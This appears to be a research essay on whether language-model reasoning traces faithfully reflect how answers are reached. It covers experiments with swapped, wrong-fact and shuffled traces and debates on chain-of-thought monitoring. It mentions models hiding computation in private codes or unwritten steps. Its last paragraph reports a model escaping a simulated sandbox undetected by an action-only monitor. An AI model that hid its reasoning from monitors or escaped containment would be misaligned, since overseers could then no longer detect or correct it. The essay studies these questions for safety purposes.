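Researchers could run this test on ordinary inputs using the method of Cox and colleagues. The first move of the direct route through a Wilson maze is fixed, so they could try to predict it from the network's internal values at the end of the maze description and at points along the trace. If the prediction is already accurate before the trace begins, the network has probably computed at least the first move from the description alone. If accuracy improves steadily along the trace, the network is probably using those positions to calculate.

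Hidden information is the least likely explanation for the network as first trained. Because it was trained on randomly swapped traces, it could not have learned to read a code, and writing one would have raised its loss.

Reinforcement learning changes both of these conditions. The network then writes a path after its own trace, so training favours any trace that helps it find the path, even if the trace is unreadable. Running the five conditions on the network before and after reinforcement learning would show whether its answers began to depend on its traces as its accuracy rose to 99.5%.

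## Whether these outputs demonstrate unfaithful reasoning

A model that writes about canned peas and then correctly counts a shark's bones looks like a plain case of unfaithful reasoning. Nobody has published the intervention that would test whether such answers depend on their traces, so anyone who draws that conclusion has to argue from the outputs alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. Read literally, the trace presents a derivation of the answer.
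2. The trace does not derive this answer from this question.
3. Answers after such traces are right far more often than chance.
4. So the answers come from computation that the traces do not state.
5. So the traces are unfaithful.

The first three statements are premises, and researchers can check each of them separately. How well they hold depends on the kind of corruption.

| Step | Swapped trace | Wrong fact | Shuffled beginning |
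|---|---|---|---|
| Presents a derivation | Yes, but of something else | Partly, since it quotes evidence | Only in the intact sentences |
| Does not derive the answer | True | True on bAbI, uncertain on CoTemp and MARCO | Often false, since the last sentence states the answer |
| Right more often than chance | True on short problems and most mazes | True | True with light shuffling |
| Answer comes from unstated computation | Follows | Follows for some answers | Follows only in part |
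| Trace is unfaithful | Follows on a literal reading | Follows for some answers | Does not follow |

### What a literal reader would see

The swapped iGSM trace reads as a derivation, but it is about canned broth and never mentions bones. A reader takes it as an account of the answer only because it appears between the question and the answer, where a derivation normally goes. The premise therefore relies on a convention about position, and a reader who knew that the model had learned from shuffled data would have no reason to accept it. The mismatch in the school problems is so obvious that it would mislead almost nobody, but few people would notice that a log of maze coordinates starts in the wrong cell.

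Wrong-fact traces are less like derivations. They name a question type and quote a sentence from the passage, but do not explain how that sentence supports the answer. When the model quotes the sentence about the Lisbon institute and then answers with the History Museum of Armenia, the quote, read literally, is poor evidence for the answer, but the trace contains no false step between the two.

In a shuffled trace, the jumbled block has no literal meaning. Only the intact sentences after it present a derivation, which takes some of its inputs from the block.

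### Whether the trace leads to the answer

A swapped trace could still end in the right number by luck. About 15% of iGSM answers are 0. If the other 22 values are equally common, the last value of a borrowed trace matches the correct answer with probability

$$0.15^2 + 22 \times \left(\frac{0.85}{22}\right)^2 \approx 0.055.$$

A model that copied its answer from randomly borrowed traces would therefore be right about 6% of the time, and one whose traces always ended in 0 would be right about 15% of the time. The swapped model was right 82% of the time, far more often than either. This kind of luck is rare in mazes, because a route through one maze almost never works in another.

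The wrong-fact data are weaker evidence. On bAbI, the trained models never quoted all the right facts. On CoTemp and MARCO, the retrieval scores are doubtful, so it is unclear how many traces fail to support their answers.

With shuffled traces this premise mostly fails, because the intact last sentence usually calculates the answer.

### How much of the accuracy is luck

Suppose a model solves a share $s$ of the problems and guesses on the rest, with probability $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is $a = s + (1-s)c$, which gives

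$$s = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}.$$

For the swapped iGSM model on problems like those in training, $a$ is 0.817 and $c$ is about 0.15, so $s$ is 78%. About 96% of its correct answers would then come from solving the problem. On problems with 15 operations, where $s$ is only 6%, as calculated earlier, about 70% of correct answers would come from guessing.

This limits what a single output can show. If the model writes about canned peas and correctly answers 0 to a 15-operation problem, it more likely guessed correctly than did hidden arithmetic. A correct answer of 11 is better evidence of hidden arithmetic, provided the model's guesses are mostly zeros.

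Question answering leaves more room to score above chance. Picking one of nine employers at random would succeed 11% of the time. Even if every bAbI question had only two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, compared with the models' 86% and 95%.

### From unstated computation to an unfaithful trace

When a model trained on swapped traces solves a short problem, the correct answer depends on quantities in the question that the trace doesn't contain. The model almost certainly combined them without writing the steps down, whether it did so while writing the trace or the answer. The small maze network needs its trace tokens to reach high accuracy and may do much of its computing while it writes them, but the trace still doesn't record that computing.

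The second inference needs a definition of faithfulness. Under Nwadike and colleagues' definition, a faithful trace must reflect the intermediate information that the model relied on. A swapped trace reflects none of the information about the current problem, so it is unfaithful by omission.

The outputs support the claim that the traces are unfaithful by omission, because the canned-peas text doesn't describe how the network reaches its correct answers. That would still be true if someone edited the text and found that the answers changed, which would show that irrelevant text can disturb the network. Without that experiment, the outputs don't support the separate claim that the answers are causally independent of the text.

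"Unfaithful reasoning" is also an imprecise name for the finding, because the fault is in the written account and the computation behind it may be sound. Nwadike and colleagues make a similar point about Stephen Hawking, whose loss of speech did not reduce his ability to reason.

### Accurate records of flawed computations

One objection is that an invalid trace may accurately record a computation that went wrong, like the trace of the model that misread 8 jars as 6. Invalidity alone would then not show whether a trace is faithful.

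This is right about many invalid traces. It explains a large part of the errors that remain in models trained on correct iGSM traces, where a misread quantity often happens to have the right value. It could also explain a wrong-fact trace that states the wrong question type but quotes the right employer, because the model may really have misclassified the question without this affecting its answer.

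It doesn't work for swapped traces, because a flawed computation that matched the trace would give the trace's own result. The model would answer with the amount of broth, and it would be right about as often as the copying model above. For the same reason, no plausible error leads from a fact about the Lisbon institute to the museum in Armenia.

A trace may accurately record a calculation that didn't produce the answer. To write a derivation about broth, the network may actually do the sums about broth, while a second computation works out the answer from the question. The outputs don't rule this out. The trace would then be faithful to those sums, but it wouldn't show readers where the answer came from, which is what they want to know.

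### Tokens as state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues against reading the traces literally. It asks the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. A sensible solver would write whatever the next interval needed, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out the mental work done in between. An observer could easily misread the board, even though it served its purpose.

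A language model is in a similar position, because each run of the network receives only the question and the tokens written so far. (Programs usually store some intermediate values to save time, but they could recompute them from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues therefore describe the trace as state, meaning information a process needs to continue, rather than a log of what the process has done.

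Their main example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones. The sixth is

$$42 = 1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1.$$

A program can calculate Catalan numbers by printing each one and reading the earlier ones back to calculate the next. It would print 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42, but the printout wouldn't show how it used those numbers. Another program could add 10 to each number before printing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would print 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, then report 42. None of the printed numbers would be the correct Catalan number, but the program would need them to calculate the right answer.

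If model traces work like the second printout, the argument's first premise is wrong, because the text was never a derivation in English and so can't be a false one.

The objection affects how we explain these outputs more than it affects their practical consequences. Someone who reads 11, 11, 12 as Catalan numbers is still mistaken, and someone who relies on the words of such a trace still misunderstands the computation. Levy and colleagues agree that the text is not a faithful explanation, and they cite the early versions of the maze and question-answering studies as evidence.

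Levy and colleagues' account of state fits shuffled traces much better than swapped ones. In the printed iGSM output from shuffled traces, the unreadable block contains a 13 that a later sentence uses, which is how state would behave. But if a network trained on swapped traces writes almost the same text about peas whatever the problem, that text can't store intermediate results. Levy and colleagues mention that each extra token slightly increases the network's capacity to compute, whatever the token is. The benefit of swapped traces in the mazes would have to come from this side effect or from something the network learned during training, and their account of state explains neither.

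The Catalan example also shows that people hold traces to different standards. The list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 is faithful by Nwadike and colleagues' standard because it contains the intermediate information that the program used. Levy and colleagues would not call it an explanation because it leaves out the procedure. Swapped traces fail both standards, so they are a stronger example of unfaithful reasoning than most in this debate.

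How far this applies to large language models depends on whether they develop private codes. Levy and colleagues suggest that pretraining may make such codes less likely. It may be easier for a model trained on vast amounts of ordinary text to store a result in words with their usual meanings, while an elaborate code would go against its training data or take extra computation. The small maze and iGSM networks had no such pretraining, so results from them can't settle the question.

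### What deliberate training can prove

The strongest objection to any broad conclusion is that these models wrote irrelevant steps because researchers trained them to. Their outputs show that a model can answer well after a trace that has nothing to do with the question, but they don't show how often that happens in models trained differently.

Training models on corrupted traces can establish that unfaithful reasoning exists, but not how common it is in other models, because the researchers induced it deliberately. Valmeekam and colleagues describe their approach as "model organism" research, after the simple species that biologists breed to study a process under controlled conditions. Measuring how often the problem occurs requires examining models that learned in other ways. Models trained on correct traces make different errors, typically misread quantities or malformed lines, and the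 studies don't report them producing derivations for some other problem.

Traces can raise accuracy and look like reasoning without showing how the model reached its answers, though many readers assume otherwise. The swapped maze model is an example. Its traces raise accuracy by more than 70 points over training without traces, and each log entry looks like part of a competent search, but the log is unrelated to the maze. Anyone who claims that another model's traces show how it reached its answers therefore needs evidence about that model beyond these two features.

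Training can also push in the opposite direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a model for writing traces that are informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a trace $T$ and an answer $A$ is

$$I(T; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid T),$$

the drop in uncertainty about the answer once someone has seen the trace. Applied to the training data discussed here, it is zero for randomly swapped traces. For correct traces it equals the whole of $H(A)$, because the trace fixes the answer.

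They tested this on three models whose traces had become less useful to a monitor after training that compressed the traces, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. In models without such damage, the traces also became more relevant to the final answer. So developers can strengthen or weaken the link between trace and answer, and the swapped-trace experiments are an extreme case.

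Mutual information between a trace and an answer doesn't measure faithfulness, though. A trace that stated the answer in its first line and followed it with irrelevant text would score as high as a full derivation, but it would show nothing about how the model reached that answer.

### What the researchers conclude

The researchers who ran these experiments disagree about what the results imply, even though their teams overlap a great deal. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University is an author of the maze, question-answering and iGSM studies and of the position paper that builds on them. The three studies' agreement on the basic findings is therefore weaker support than agreement between three independent groups would be.

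Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces help accuracy for reasons unrelated to what the traces mean to a reader, and they warn against treating traces as evidence of human-like or algorithmic behaviour. Part of their argument is that if trace validity reliably predicted correct answers, every correct path would follow a valid trace. That is a very strict test, since a signal can be useful without being perfect. In their Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces, validity strongly predicted a correct path.

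The results on trace length better support the warning. People often take a long trace as a sign that a model is working hard on a difficult problem. On Wilson mazes, the model trained on correct Wilson traces did write longer traces when the maze needed a longer search, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On Searchformer-style mazes, the correlation was 0.02. So even after training on correct traces, the model's trace length reflected difficulty on familiar mazes but not on unfamiliar ones.

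Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Position*, the conference version of the anthropomorphism paper cited earlier. They accept that traces can have a readable meaning, but argue that this may be a "fortuitous coincidence" that results from similar explanations in the training data, with no matching computation inside the model. They consider it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings until there is more than circumstantial evidence of such a match, and recommend checking the answers instead.

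In one user study, people who couldn't verify an answer themselves saw it either alone or with a trace or a summary of one. The traces and summaries made them more willing to accept wrong answers. In another, training other models on DeepSeek R1's long traces gave the best accuracy, yet people rated those traces lowest for interpretability. Both studies are good reasons not to show users a trace as proof that an answer is right, but they don't show that a trace contains no information for a trained monitor looking for something specific.

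Checking answers works well for mazes, where a program can quickly verify a path, but it is less helpful when the concern is how a model got its result. A program may pass every test by exploiting a gap in the tests, and the final output may not reveal this. Kambhampati and colleagues partly account for this by treating a model's calls to outside tools separately from its trace. Those calls must be valid input for the tools, so a monitor can interpret them literally.

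Puduppully and colleagues draw the narrowest conclusion. They write that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and they didn't measure whether traces are faithful records. They don't dispute that monitoring can be useful when traces are imperfect, but they reject the assumption that traces which are reliable on familiar tasks will stay reliable on harder ones.

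They also separate the two kinds of corruption. Their shuffled models show that a trace can be useful without ever being valid, while the swapped models show that it can be "pure ritual". This is a good distinction, but "ritual" slightly overstates their evidence because it suggests that the text has no effect on the answer. The swapped model does slightly worse than the no-trace model, so the irrelevant text may well make some of its answers worse.

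A monitor can learn a lot from an invalid trace, as the misread-jar example showed, so they are too strict in describing validity as a prerequisite for interpreting what a trace means. A fall in validity is still a reasonable warning sign.

### Tasks that need a written trace

Other researchers defend reading traces for safety, which doesn't require a trace to be a valid derivation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If a trace mentions a plan to delete the log files, a monitor can act on it even if the trace also contains wrong arithmetic. The researchers accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and they want developers to use trace monitoring alongside other safety methods. They also warn that the ability to monitor traces may be fragile and ask developers to consider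 how their decisions affect it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, are more sceptical and argue that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The two positions are compatible, because a trace can be a poor explanation of the model's answer and still reveal a plan to misbehave.

A central part of the case for monitoring is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing things down. Nwadike and colleagues set out the theory by describing a search as a series of states,

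$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \dots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1}),$$

where both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. The fixed number of layers prevents a search of unlimited length within one run of the network, but in an idealised setting a transformer that writes $t$ tokens can simulate any computation of $t$ steps. If a task really needs this, its intermediate states have to appear in the trace in some form.

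The maze results do not necessarily contradict the theory, even though finding a route is a search and the swapped model does it without writing the search down. The theory concerns what happens as problems grow, but every maze in the study has the same 30 × 30 grid, and a network with enough layers can learn to handle problems up to a fixed size. The model also writes its path one cell at a time, so the answer itself stores some of the state. It therefore takes experiments on a particular model to determine whether it needs a trace for a particular task.

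The iGSM results fit the theory well, since irrelevant traces did little harm on short problems but were almost useless on long ones. This suggests that a trace has to be relevant when a problem is too long for the network to solve without intermediate results. Those are also the problems where traces are most useful to a monitor.

However, a trace can be necessary without being readable. The iGSM model trained with 30% of sentences shuffled very likely needed its traces on long problems, but part of each trace was a jumble of tokens. A monitor who saw one would know that the model had done some work but might not be able to tell what it was.

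A necessary trace can also be incomplete. A model might need to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation but leave out a short consideration that decided which calculation to do. In the item lists of Hao and colleagues, by contrast, the trace contained an instruction that the models followed but rarely mentioned when asked. Short, decisive steps may matter more for safety than long calculations, and the theory does not guarantee that a model will write them down.

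Large deployed models can do far more without visible steps than these small networks. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes UK AI Security Institute tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction before fine-tuning and to some changes in architecture, so it is likely to keep growing. As it grows, traces could be irrelevant to the answer on more tasks, though neither source measures how often this happens. The institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties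 that make models monitorable are weakening. Monitoring only a model's actions is not a safe substitute for monitoring its reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an action-only monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour would take long reasoning.
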